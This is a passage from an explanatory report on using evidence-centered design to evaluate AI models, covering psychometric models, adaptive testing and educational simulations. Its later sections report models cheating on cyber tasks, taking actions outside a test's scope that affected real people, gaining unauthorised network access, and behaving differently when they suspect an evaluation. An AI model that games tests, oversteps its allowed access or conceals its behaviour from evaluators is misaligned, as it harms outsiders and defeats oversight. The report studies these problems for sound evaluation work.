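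Kearns developed the structured capabilities model to deal with the effect of size. The starting point is ordinary factor analysis, in which a model's scores x depend on a few hidden capabilities f:

x = Lf + e

L measures how strongly each capability affects each score, and e is error. Kearns lets the capabilities depend on n, the number of weights in the model, so that f = w log n + u, where w is the effect of size and u is whatever size doesn't explain. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relationship between capability and score.

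The data came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public record of results for open models, and covered 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. In ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explained, and scores on it rose with model size. In the structured capabilities model, the three main factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary analysis was mostly a stand-in for size.

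The results only partly support this. Transforming the scores without adding size produced almost the same three factors (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures of fit that penalise complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit.

Kearns also tested whether the capabilities predicted scores on a set of questions left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that also estimates capabilities from benchmark scores. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from one set of questions, on temporal sequences.

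An evaluator could set priors by adding model size to a Bayesian network as a variable that points to each skill. A large model would then start with a higher prior probability of having each skill than a small one. This works for open models, but many developers of commercial models don't publish their models' sizes. Release date could replace size, though it is a weaker predictor of what a model can do.

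### Diagnostic models of language models

Several teams have fitted cognitive diagnosis models to language models. In its basic form, such a model is a Bayesian network with a layer of skills above a layer of questions. A table called a Q-matrix shows which skills each question requires, and this determines the arrows between the layers. According to *Curriculum Brain* (2026), people have traditionally built Q-matrices by hand, which has been the main obstacle to using these models on a large scale. *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which evaluates language models on finance, still relies on experts to link questions to 70 concepts.

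In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) automated the first draft of the table. They grouped 903 hard mathematics problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text, then revised the table using the answers of 2,765 models. For example, based on the text alone, a problem about the shortest distance from a point to a curve required only "range of functions". The revision added "solve equations", which the solution does involve. This resembles HYDRIVE's procedure, with text analysis in place of the instructors.

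The resulting profiles show differences that an overall average hides. DeepSeek models had an average mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations. But the method adds little to overall rankings of models, because average mastery and plain accuracy ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.96).

The same data show why a leaderboard is a poor substitute for a population of models. Models based on Llama 2 averaged 28.5 per cent, while those based on Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 averaged between 12 and 16 per cent. Selection may explain much of this gap, because Liu, Xu and Gu removed every model that scored below 5 per cent, which could have left only the strongest models based on Llama 2. An evaluator who set priors from these averages would expect a new model based on Llama 2 to outscore a new one based on Llama 3.

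In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,811 models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. A language model listed the skills each question requires, and software merged them into 100. Three human annotators checked a sample of 780 pairs of skills and questions, and at least two agreed with 84 per cent of them. A small neural network replaces the conditional probability tables and is designed so that a higher level of any skill never reduces the predicted chance of success.

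The most useful result for evaluators is that information from earlier models can help a lot when a test is short. Arda and colleagues built a prior from 3,048 models and tried it on 200 others. Before a new model had answered anything, the prior predicted its benchmark scores with an average error of 9.5 percentage points. After 100 randomly chosen answers, the error fell to 6.1 points. Simply counting the correct answers among those 100 gave an error of 10.7 points, which is worse than using the prior with no answers.

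But the new models came from the same collection as the old ones. When the team left two benchmarks out of the training data, its predictions for questions from those benchmarks were no better than chance. The skill estimates also added almost nothing to a simpler breakdown, each model's accuracy on 38 groups of questions within the benchmarks. After the team controlled for that accuracy, the correlation between a skill estimate and success on new questions about that skill was only 0.02.

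The relationships between skills varied too. Of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules, but most of the 167 models that had mastered divisibility rules had not mastered dice rolls. A designer might want to build such a link into a network, as HYDRIVE did with related kinds of system knowledge. But when the team looked for links separately in five model families, any two families shared only 9 to 31 per cent of the links found in either. Links found in one family may therefore mislead an evaluator testing another.

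### The case for item-level data

Estimating the table for a question requires knowing which models got that question right, which a benchmark's total score doesn't show. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, argue that evaluators should publish the result for every item. They have started a repository, OpenEval, with more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million responses and scores.

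To show what can be learned from such data, they compared items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with items from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For each item, they calculated the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84, so it separated strong models from weak ones very well. On two other MMLU items, models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do worse, which may indicate a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. MMLU-Pro had far fewer such items, as its designers had intended.

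The team also looked for hidden dimensions in MMLU-Pro and found four, which seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning rather than school subjects. GPT-5 suggested labels, which the researchers revised by hand. As they had predicted, the dimension they called formal, multi-step modelling correlated with scores on separate science and mathematics tests. They call this evidence suggestive, not definitive.

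These analyses used 66 models for MMLU and 72 for MMLU-Pro, many of them presumably related, so the estimates for individual items are rough. Some OpenEval datasets cover thousands of models, but others cover only dozens. Adding items can't make up for a shortage of models, because each new item needs its own table.

Publishing items also makes them more likely to end up in training data, so some researchers would rather encrypt benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy would widen the gap between those who have access and those who don't, and that open results help people detect contamination. A compromise would be to publish each item's scores and a description of its features, but not its text. This would be enough to estimate the network's probability tables, but without the text, outsiders could not have discovered that the bAbI deduction items grouped by the animal in the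 answer.

### Numbers for the fault-diagnosis network

The software company has only a handful of earlier agents to learn from, so its priors are largely guesses. They matter a lot while there are few results. If the company had started with a belief of 0.8 in the agent's diagnosis rather than 0.5, the same failure and pass would have left it at 0.43 instead of 0.16. It should therefore report its conclusion under several priors. The choice of prior will matter less as results accumulate, but more results won't correct a wrong table, because the company uses the same table for every task of that kind.

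The company does have an advantage over the designers of HYDRIVE, who could not switch off a trainee's knowledge of the canopy. In its paired tasks, the version that requires little tool use comes close to testing the agent as if it had perfect tool skills. The company can also remove the search tool. Comparing pass rates across these conditions would show how much success on each kind of task depends on getting the information, and the engineers could use this to correct their tables. But repeated runs of one agent only show how that agent behaves, so the company would still need to test several unrelated models before using the same tables for a new one.

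## The four processes of test delivery and evaluation software

The software company now has tasks, scoring rules and a network, but it still needs a way to run the test. *Enhancing the Design and Delivery of Assessment Systems* (Almond, Steinberg and Mislevy, 2002) divides this work into four processes that share a library of tasks and scoring data.

| Process | What it does | What it takes from the library |
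|---|---|---|
| Activity selection | Chooses the next task or ends the test | Descriptions of the tasks, such as topic and difficulty |
| Presentation | Gives the task to the test taker and captures the work product | Materials and settings |
| Evidence identification, or response processing | Turns the work product into observables | Answer keys and rubrics |
| Evidence accumulation, or summary scoring | Updates beliefs about the test taker's attributes | Statistical weights, such as the difficulty of a question |

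Almond and colleagues argue that every assessment has these processes, even a parent's first motorway trip with a newly licensed child. People or software can carry out any of them. Mislevy and Riconscente add that the gap between identifying evidence and accumulating it may be milliseconds or weeks.

### One task through the cycle

Almond and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an invented test of Chinese. In one kind of task, the test taker hears a word, such as *rén* ("man"), and picks the matching character from a list. This task could be part of an admission exam.

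1. Activity selection picks the task and sends presentation an *instruction* to start it.
2. Presentation plays the recording, shows the list and captures the answer. It passes on a *work product*, which identifies the option the test taker chose.
3. Evidence identification compares the work product with the answer key and passes on an *observation*, in this case "incorrect".
4. Evidence accumulation uses the observation to update the *scoring record*, which holds the current beliefs about the test taker's proficiency.
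5. Activity selection consults the scoring record and either picks another task or ends the test.

Designers must decide how much information each message contains. If the work product were the position of a mouse click, its meaning would depend on the screen layout. If it were only "incorrect", nobody could later find out which wrong character the test taker had picked.

That choice matters in a tutoring program. A learner who picks the character for *rèn* ("appoint") has probably confused two tones, while one who picks *rù* ("enter") has probably confused two characters that differ mainly in stroke order. The program needs a new evidence rule and a more detailed scoring record, but it can reuse the task unchanged.

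The program also gives two kinds of feedback. Task-level feedback responds to a single answer, for example by pointing out a wrong tone straight away. Summary feedback draws on the scoring record and might show learners that they can read the characters in a lesson but not write them. The admission exam needs only summary feedback, which is one score at the end.

### The match with Inspect and HELM

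Inspect is an evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. According to its documentation, an evaluation combines a dataset of prompts and correct answers, a solver that produces a response to each prompt, and a scorer that grades the responses. The scorer also specifies metrics, such as accuracy, that summarise the grades.

| Part of the architecture | Closest part of Inspect | Quality of the match |
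|---|---|---|
| Shared library | Dataset | Close, but a record of what each task is evidence of is optional |
| Activity selection | None by default, since Inspect runs every task | Poor |
| Presentation | Solver | Partial, because the solver can also contain the agent |
| Evidence identification | Scorer | Close |
| Evidence accumulation | Metrics | Close in function, but the usual metric is a mean |

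HELM is similarly divided into scenarios, adaptation and metrics, and it also fixes its items in advance. Neither harness normally uses one result to choose the next task. Unlike a Bayesian network, a mean can't separate several attributes.

In the ECD architecture, the test taker is separate from all four processes. An Inspect solver, however, may be a complete agent with its own prompt and tools, so it both presents the task and forms part of the examinee. In one of Inspect's examples, an agent searches a computer for hidden text and has up to three attempts to give the right answer. The agent therefore gets task-level feedback during the test, and its score measures how often it succeeds within three attempts when each one is checked.

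### Rescoring, swapping and tracing

Keeping the processes separate lets evaluators apply a new scoring rule to old work. OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench changed the ranking of models without requiring any new answers from them. This can save a lot of money with agents, since a single run may cost thousands of dollars. But the saved work product must contain the information used by the new rule. Almond and colleagues point out that a picture of a handwritten character doesn't record the order of the strokes, so an examiner who kept only pictures could not score stroke order later. Similarly, evaluators who save only an agent's final answers cannot later score how it reached them.

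Evaluators can also change the scaffold and keep the scorer. In Inspect, they can replace the built-in agent with an external one such as Claude Code and run it on the same tasks. This works only if the scorer can read the new agent's output. In one of Inspect's mathematics examples, the scorer looks for a line beginning "ANSWER:", and a separate prompt instructs the model to write one. If a new scaffold left out that prompt, the scorer would not find the line and would mark correct solutions wrong. The required format therefore belongs in the task model, where the designers of both the scaffold and the scorer can see it.

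A third benefit is that evaluators can trace a changed score to its source. Suppose the software company's agent scores 74 per cent in spring and 65 per cent on the same tasks in autumn, after the company updated the scaffold and tightened the rule for a correct diagnosis. The engineers apply the new rule to the spring logs and get 68 per cent, so the rule accounts for 6 of the 9 points lost. The other 3 are due to the scaffold or noise.

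Evaluators can easily lose this benefit by accident. One of Inspect's ready-made scorers uses the model under test as the grader unless the evaluator names another. An evaluator who compares two models with the default setting changes both the examinee and the grader, and can't tell which caused a difference in the scores.

Outsiders usually know too little about a published score to trace it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt template, was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half of the cases. The paper's tool gives each score a full path that identifies what was measured. For example, it shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH"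 is its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500.

Common file formats make such tracing easier. Mislevy and Riconscente describe an educational standard, Question and Test Interoperability, that specifies how software encodes the messages between the four processes, but not what the messages contain. Every Eval Ever, one of the sources Reuel and colleagues used, is a similar standard for AI evaluation results and has converters for Inspect, HELM and the EleutherAI harness.

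### A machine-readable record of the construct

A harness can check automatically that every task has an answer, but it can't check that the tasks cover the construct if the construct is defined only in prose. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (von Davier, October 2026) proposed storing the definition as a graph that software can read. One part of the graph contains the skills and the relations between them, and another contains the tasks, scoring rules and results. Links between the two parts record which skill each task should measure. Every entry has a version number and a record of who or what added it, and on what basis.

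Software could then find skills that no task covers, reject tasks that break the blueprint, and trace a reported claim to the version of the construct behind it. Von Davier, who works at Duolingo, is writing about tests for people that AI systems help to write and run. People who evaluate AI could also use such a record, for example to see which of *L2-Bench*'s 31 subcompetencies a shortened version would leave out. Von Davier accepts that passing these checks is not evidence of validity, because a task can follow a bad blueprint perfectly.

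### Adaptive testing of language models

In an adaptive test, activity selection uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Exams such as the GRE have long worked this way. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing the same with AI, partly because evaluating one language model on all of HELM could take more than 4,000 hours of GPU time or cost $10,000 in fees.

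Evaluators first use earlier models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty, b, and sharpness of separation, a, as in item response theory. The test of a new model can start with a random question, as in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the model's ability θ and picks the unused question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would tell it about θ:

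I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P), where P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the model's chance of answering correctly. According to *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information so far, and testing can stop once this error is small enough. The following invented example is for a model with an estimated ability of 1. The last column shows how many questions of each kind would reduce the standard error to 0.3.

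| Question | a | b | Chance of success | Information | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −1.5 | 92% | 0.07 | 159 |
| Well matched | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| Very hard | 1 | 3.0 | 12% | 0.10 | 106 |
| Fairly hard, with sharp separation | 2 | 1.8 | 17% | 0.56 | 20 |

The software would pick the last question, because its sharp separation more than makes up for its being a little too hard.

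Studies report that far fewer questions can give similar results. Zhuang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rodriguez and others in which 50 of nearly 1,000 questions produced a ranking with a Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the full test's ranking, meaning that about one pair of systems in twenty came out in a different order. They also cite Kipnis and others, who reconstructed scores on six benchmarks from 3 per cent or less of the questions, though they used a fixed short test rather than one adapted to each model.

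*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no proportion of questions that evaluators can always safely drop. Simple random samples sometimes do about as well as cleverer methods, especially when new models are much stronger than those used to choose the questions. Adaptive tests take longer per question, because the software must wait for the answers to one question or batch before choosing the next. They also give each model questions suited to its ability, so a strong model and a weak one may both get about half right. Evaluators must therefore compare estimated abilities rather than percentages of correct answers.

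Adaptive testing can also reduce coverage, which is harder to notice. Zhuang and colleagues reason that a model that keeps failing hard questions doesn't need harder ones. This assumes that all models find roughly the same things hard, but models that solve advanced problems sometimes fail to count coffee mugs. An adaptive test that had moved on to difficult questions would never reveal this failure. ECD designers can protect coverage with constraints in the assembly model. Almond and colleagues suggest, for example, at least five very common characters, ten common, ten uncommon and five rare. Such constraints make the test less efficient, because the software must ask questions it would otherwise skip.

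The UK AI Security Institute's *Early Stopping* page describes a hook for adaptive testing in Inspect. Before each run of a task, a rule written by the evaluator can skip that run based on earlier results, and the log records what was skipped. The rule can only accept or skip the next scheduled run, whereas a classic adaptive test can choose any unused question.

Choosing questions by how much information they provide also requires estimates of their difficulty, which new or safety-critical benchmarks may lack, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* points out. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) offers an alternative, optstop, that needs no such estimates. It keeps sampling until the credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score, is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten repetitions of each, it would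 have avoided between 57 and 97 per cent of the runs. Its scores differed from the full test's by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

Pilditch stresses that every item remains eligible, but optstop may not run them all. In the trial with the largest saving, it would have stopped after 54 runs, so it would have missed at least 146 of the 200 items. The savings would also be smaller in an evaluation that planned fewer repetitions.

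Stopping early is riskiest when a rare success matters. A model that completes a dangerous task on 1 per cent of attempts has an 82 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which delays stopping. None of the nine trials triggered this safeguard, though Pilditch tested it separately.

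### Choosing the next task in the fault-diagnosis example

The software company uses a fixed set of tasks for its main claim, because adaptive selection would distort the success rate. It also runs a second, adaptive set to find out why the agent fails.

Suppose the agent has failed one main task, which has lowered the company's estimate of the probability that it can diagnose faults from 0.5 to 0.23. The next task could be a tool check, or a new fault for which the company supplies the relevant code and log lines. The company assumes that agents pass the second kind of task with probability 0.9 if they can diagnose faults and 0.2 if they can't, regardless of their tool skills.

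| Next task | Chance that the agent passes | Belief in diagnosis after a pass | Belief in diagnosis after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool check | 75% | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Fault with code and log lines supplied | 36% | 0.57 | 0.04 |

The agent will probably pass the tool check, and a pass would change the company's belief in the agent's diagnosis less than either result on the new fault would. Activity selection should therefore choose the new fault. If the company mainly wanted to know whether the agent can use its tools, the tool check would be better.

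## Simulations and games as precedents for agent evaluation

After activity selection has determined the next task, a test taker working in a simulation chooses what happens within it. A trainee repairing a simulated computer network might begin by reading an error log or restarting a machine, and each choice changes what the trainee sees afterwards. At the end, the examiner has a record of hundreds of actions rather than a list of answers to mark.

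According to *Assessing Complex Problem-Solving Performances* (Bennett, Jenkins and colleagues, 2003), long simulated tasks produce an overwhelming amount of data, draw on several attributes at once, and yield observations that depend on one another. For example, a trainee diagnosing a network fault who misreads the first error message may spend twenty minutes in the wrong part of the network, and an examiner who marked down every wasted command would penalize one mistake many times. If the trainee instead guesses the fault straight away, the examiner never sees how they would have searched for it.

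Educational designers were working on these problems long before anyone had an AI agent to evaluate.

### NetPASS and Cisco's network simulations

NetPASS was a prototype test of computer network design, implementation and troubleshooting for the Cisco Networking Academy, a training programme run by the network equipment maker. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Align Formative and Summative Assessment*, Bauer and Williamson present it as a way to make feedback during a course consistent with the assessment at the end.

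Levy and Mislevy (2004) describe its measurement model. As in HYDRIVE, experts supplied the first estimates of the probabilities linking skills to performance. Data then refined these estimates through Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a hard calculation by drawing many random samples. The model also allowed for dependence between aspects of the same performance, which helps avoid counting the same evidence twice.

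Packet Tracer, another of the academy's simulators, gives examiners two kinds of data: the final configuration of the network and a log of how the learner got there. Examiners need the log to distinguish a methodical search from trial and error that ends in the same working network. The developers had to revise the scoring rules repeatedly, alternating between analysing learners' data and discussing it with networking experts.

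Behrens, Mislevy and DiCerbo (2010) report that ECD had by then guided the academy's work for more than ten years, during which the academy delivered 100 million exams in over 160 countries and built simulation-based tools. ECD can therefore work at a large scale, but the number of exams is not evidence that the scores were accurate.

### SimCityEDU: Pollution Challenge!

In SimCityEDU, released in November 2013, school students act as mayors and try to grow their cities without too much pollution. The game assesses systems thinking, the ability to see how the parts of a system affect one another. According to Flanigan (2014), it tracks more than 3,000 data points and reports on them to teachers. GlassLab, which developed the game, recorded every click and which objects a student's mouse hovered over.

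Most of these records become evidence only when someone supplies a warrant. An interviewee in Flanigan's article thinks that a student who builds one bus stop, then waits before placing others, has an eye for problem-solving. That may be right, but the student may also have run out of money or been talking to a neighbour. To favour the problem-solving explanation, a designer would want to know whether the student looked at the traffic or pollution figures while waiting.

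The scoring rules couldn't rely on a model solution either. Games and Learning's *When the Stars Align* explains that players can solve a challenge in several ways and take many of the steps in any order, with no order necessarily better. A designer can still look for signs that a player expects side effects. Suppose one player demolishes a coal power station and then discovers that the city has no electricity, while another builds a replacement first. Both may end with the same clean city, but the second player gives better evidence of systems thinking. The blackout also changes the rest of the first player's test, because that player must deal with a crisis the second never sees.

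According to the same article, which first appeared on GlassLab's own blog, students and teachers found the game exciting, and it gave them insight into students' systems thinking. Enthusiasm is a reason to use a game in class, but to find out whether its scores reflect the intended skills, researchers have to compare them with a measure from outside the game, as Valerie Shute's team did with a physics game.

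### The physics game and its outside tests

Shute calls her approach stealth assessment because it builds the assessment invisibly into a game. In Newton's Playground, later renamed Physics Playground, players guide a green ball to a red balloon by drawing ramps, levers, pendulums and springboards that obey the laws of physics. The game was meant to measure creativity, persistence and conceptual understanding of Newtonian physics.

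*Assessment and Learning of Qualitative Physics in Newton's Playground* (Shute, Ventura and Kim, 2013) describes a trial in which 167 American students aged about 13 to 15 played for around four hours. Software identified each machine from its behaviour. For example, it recorded a pendulum strike if an object hanging from one pin had swung more than 20 degrees, touched the ball and sent it across more than 15 per cent of the screen. These rules agreed with human judgments about 95 per cent of the time. A player who solved a problem with fewer than three objects won a gold trophy, which the designers took as a sign of mastering that machine. A solution with more objects won silver.

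Before playing, the students took a short multiple-choice physics test. If gold trophies reflect an understanding of physics, they should correlate with scores on this test, and more strongly than silver trophies do.

| Machine | Correlation of silver trophies with the physics test | Correlation of gold trophies with the physics test |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Lever | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Pendulum | 0.06 | 0.31 |
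| Springboard | 0.29 | 0.40 |

The pattern is as predicted, but the correlations are modest. The highest is 0.40, which means the trophies and the test share only 16 per cent of their variance. Part of the reason is that each form of the test had just 12 questions. Students' scores on the two forms, one taken before the game and one after, correlated at only 0.60.

The game also measured things other than physics. Among students with the same score on the first test, those who often played video games tended to win more gold trophies (a correlation of 0.27), and girls won fewer than boys (−0.47). The second correlation is stronger than any in the table. Some of the gap may reflect knowledge of physics that the 12-question test missed, but a teacher who graded students by their trophies would probably have been grading their gaming experience too.

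In pilot tests, some players solved problems by stacking many tiny objects instead of building a machine, so the designers limited players to ten objects per problem.

*The validity of a game-based assessment of persistence* (Ventura and Shute, 2013) used the same game to measure persistence. A player's score was the average time spent on problems they failed to solve or solved only well enough for a silver trophy. Ventura and Shute compared this score with the time students spent on impossible puzzles, such as anagrams that made no word. The two measures correlated at 0.51 among the 70 students who had won the fewest gold trophies, but at only 0.22 among the other 84. Ventura and Shute had expected this difference because good players rarely got stuck and so had few occasions to persist. The game score also predicted the weaker players' results on the final physics test, after allowing for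 their earlier knowledge, but it did not predict the stronger players' results.

Likewise, an evaluation that an agent completes without difficulty can't show what the agent would do when blocked, so some safety tests deliberately include impossible tasks.

### Difficulties shared with agent evaluations

Separating the target attribute from skill at the game is just as hard with agents. Familiarity with a particular scaffold or command line can raise an agent's score, just as gaming experience raised the students' scores. Agents also find shortcuts like the stacked objects. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a July study by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cyber tasks. The game's designers could see the stacks on the screen, so they could easily fix the problem by limiting the number of objects. An agent's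 shortcut may be somewhere in a log of thousands of lines, and the Institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

Long tasks also produce little evidence per hour. The 70 weaker players in Ventura and Shute's study each won fewer than nine gold trophies in about four hours, or roughly two for each kind of machine. Ventura and Shute could not calculate the usual reliability statistic for their persistence score because students attempted different problems.

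Evaluators often try to get more information from a long agent run by counting the steps completed. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* describes an earlier 32-step network simulation by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. These averages distinguish the models better than a list of passes and failures would. But the steps can't be treated as 32 separate questions, because an agent that gets stuck at one step may never reach later ones it could have completed.

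Building the environment also costs money, and GlassLab saved some by adapting a commercial game, the version of SimCity released in March 2013. School games can also stay useful for years, because each year's new pupils are about as able as the last. By contrast, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network simulation. They expected it to remain challenging for some time, but the new models solved it the first time the Institute tested them.

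### The network simulation of December 2026

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the simulation tests whether a model can find its own way into a network whose builders reviewed its security and planted no route in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

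| Condition | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Could a customer get the same result from the public version? |
| No active defenders | Would a security team notice the intrusion and stop it? |
| Extra starting access | Would the models succeed from the intended starting point? |
| A single network | How often would they succeed on other networks? |

The conditions support a narrower claim that, without safeguards and with the access they had, both Astra models can reliably compromise this hardened but undefended network with no human help. "Reliably" is fair for GPT-6.2 Astra, because a model that succeeded on only 77 per cent of attempts would have about a 4 per cent chance of 12 successes in a row. But more runs on the same network can't settle the last question in the table, because they repeat a single task, like a pupil solving the same problem twelve times.

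Switching off the safeguards suits a claim about what people could do if they got around them. The setup error is harder to reconcile with that claim because nobody planned it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone was not enough to succeed, but the Astra models may still have needed it. New runs with the error corrected would test whether they did.

The Institute was similarly careful about its earlier simulation, saying only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That advice makes sense even if the models would succeed against only some real networks, because checking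 defences costs much less than a successful attack.

### Models that suspect a test

A student who plays SimCityEDU knows that the city isn't real, but this does little to weaken the game's evidence about systems thinking. An artificial setting matters much more when evaluators want to know how a model will behave, because the model may act differently when a task looks like a test than when it looks like real work.

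People also change their behaviour when watched. A learner driver slows down for the examiner, and a job applicant may give flattering answers to a personality questionnaire. In those cases, the examiner knows that the candidate is aware of being tested. Education has no close precedent for the uncertainty evaluators face with a model. Its suspicion that it is being tested can vary from run to run, and evaluators have to infer it from the model's written reasoning or internal activity, which may not reveal it.

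The suspicion is now common. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports tests of models before release, in one of which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, or acting on it. Still, the figure creates a problem for inference. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. The rate that evaluators observe is

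r = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Suppose evaluators find 10 cases of misconduct in 1,000 runs, a rate of 1 per cent, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. Then r₀ may be zero if all 10 cases come from those 960 runs, but it is about 25 per cent if they all come from the other 40. This rate matters more if the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use. Evaluators can check which runs the cases came from, but with only 40 runs, a true rate of 7 per cent would be plausible even if none of them contained misconduct. The 40 runs may also be unusual, for example because they were shorter and gave the model fewer clues. In some of them, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

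How much suspicion changes behaviour seems to depend on the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it agrees with older research described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), in which covert harmful behaviour increased when a model's awareness of a test was removed and decreased when it was added.

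Hsu and Arnesen's (2026) OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but a correct description of the evaluation's purpose improved its results, and a false one made them worse. Some models may therefore have done badly because they guessed the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a skill test might ignore a warning in order to finish the job. So evaluators can't assume that tests make models look better than they are.

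When a model suspects it is being tested, it can also be unclear why scores have improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a UK AI Security Institute cyber test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether this reflects better training or awareness of being tested. In ECD's terms, test awareness is an alternative explanation that the test was not designed to rule out.

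### Remedies and their limits

Designers can start by removing clues that a scenario is simulated, such as tools that return inconsistent data. A more thorough approach starts from real work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes conversations from a recent deployment, strips out identifying details, and has the new model respond in place of the old one. This gives evaluators realistic situations in the proportions in which they occur, but few that are both rare and dangerous.

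It also helps to treat the model's beliefs about the test as a task model variable. Evaluators can run the same task with no mention of a test, with a true description of its purpose and with a false one, then report how far the results differ. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness of a test from invariance, which means behaving the same way regardless. If a model is aware of tests but invariant, its results are still informative. Anthropic's audit found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness had shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices, but cheema argues that the published results give little idea of how, or by how much, it changed the model's behaviour. One weakness of comparing different descriptions of a test is that being told about it may not affect a model in the same way as working it out.

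Training a model not to mention its suspicions would be a poor remedy because it might only hide them. Hobbhahn warns that no clear solution avoids this risk.

The most direct check is to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of its models during training and internal use, and with auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* explains that this approach is limited because even indirect measures of a model's suspicion must be validated against deployment data. But evaluators want to know whether a model will show the most dangerous kinds of behaviour before deployment begins.

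Greater realism also carries risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident in its own testing. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and that it has since tightened the controls. Restricting access protects outsiders, but it also makes the simulation less realistic and may give a model another reason to suspect a test.

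## A benchmark built with the framework

NetPASS and the other educational simulations tested people. Only one team appears to have published a benchmark for language models expressly built with ECD, and its format is much simpler than a simulation. *A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark* (Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,936 multiple-choice questions in Russian about pedagogy and education. The team wanted to find out whether language models are good enough to help teachers, and whether teachers can rely on them.

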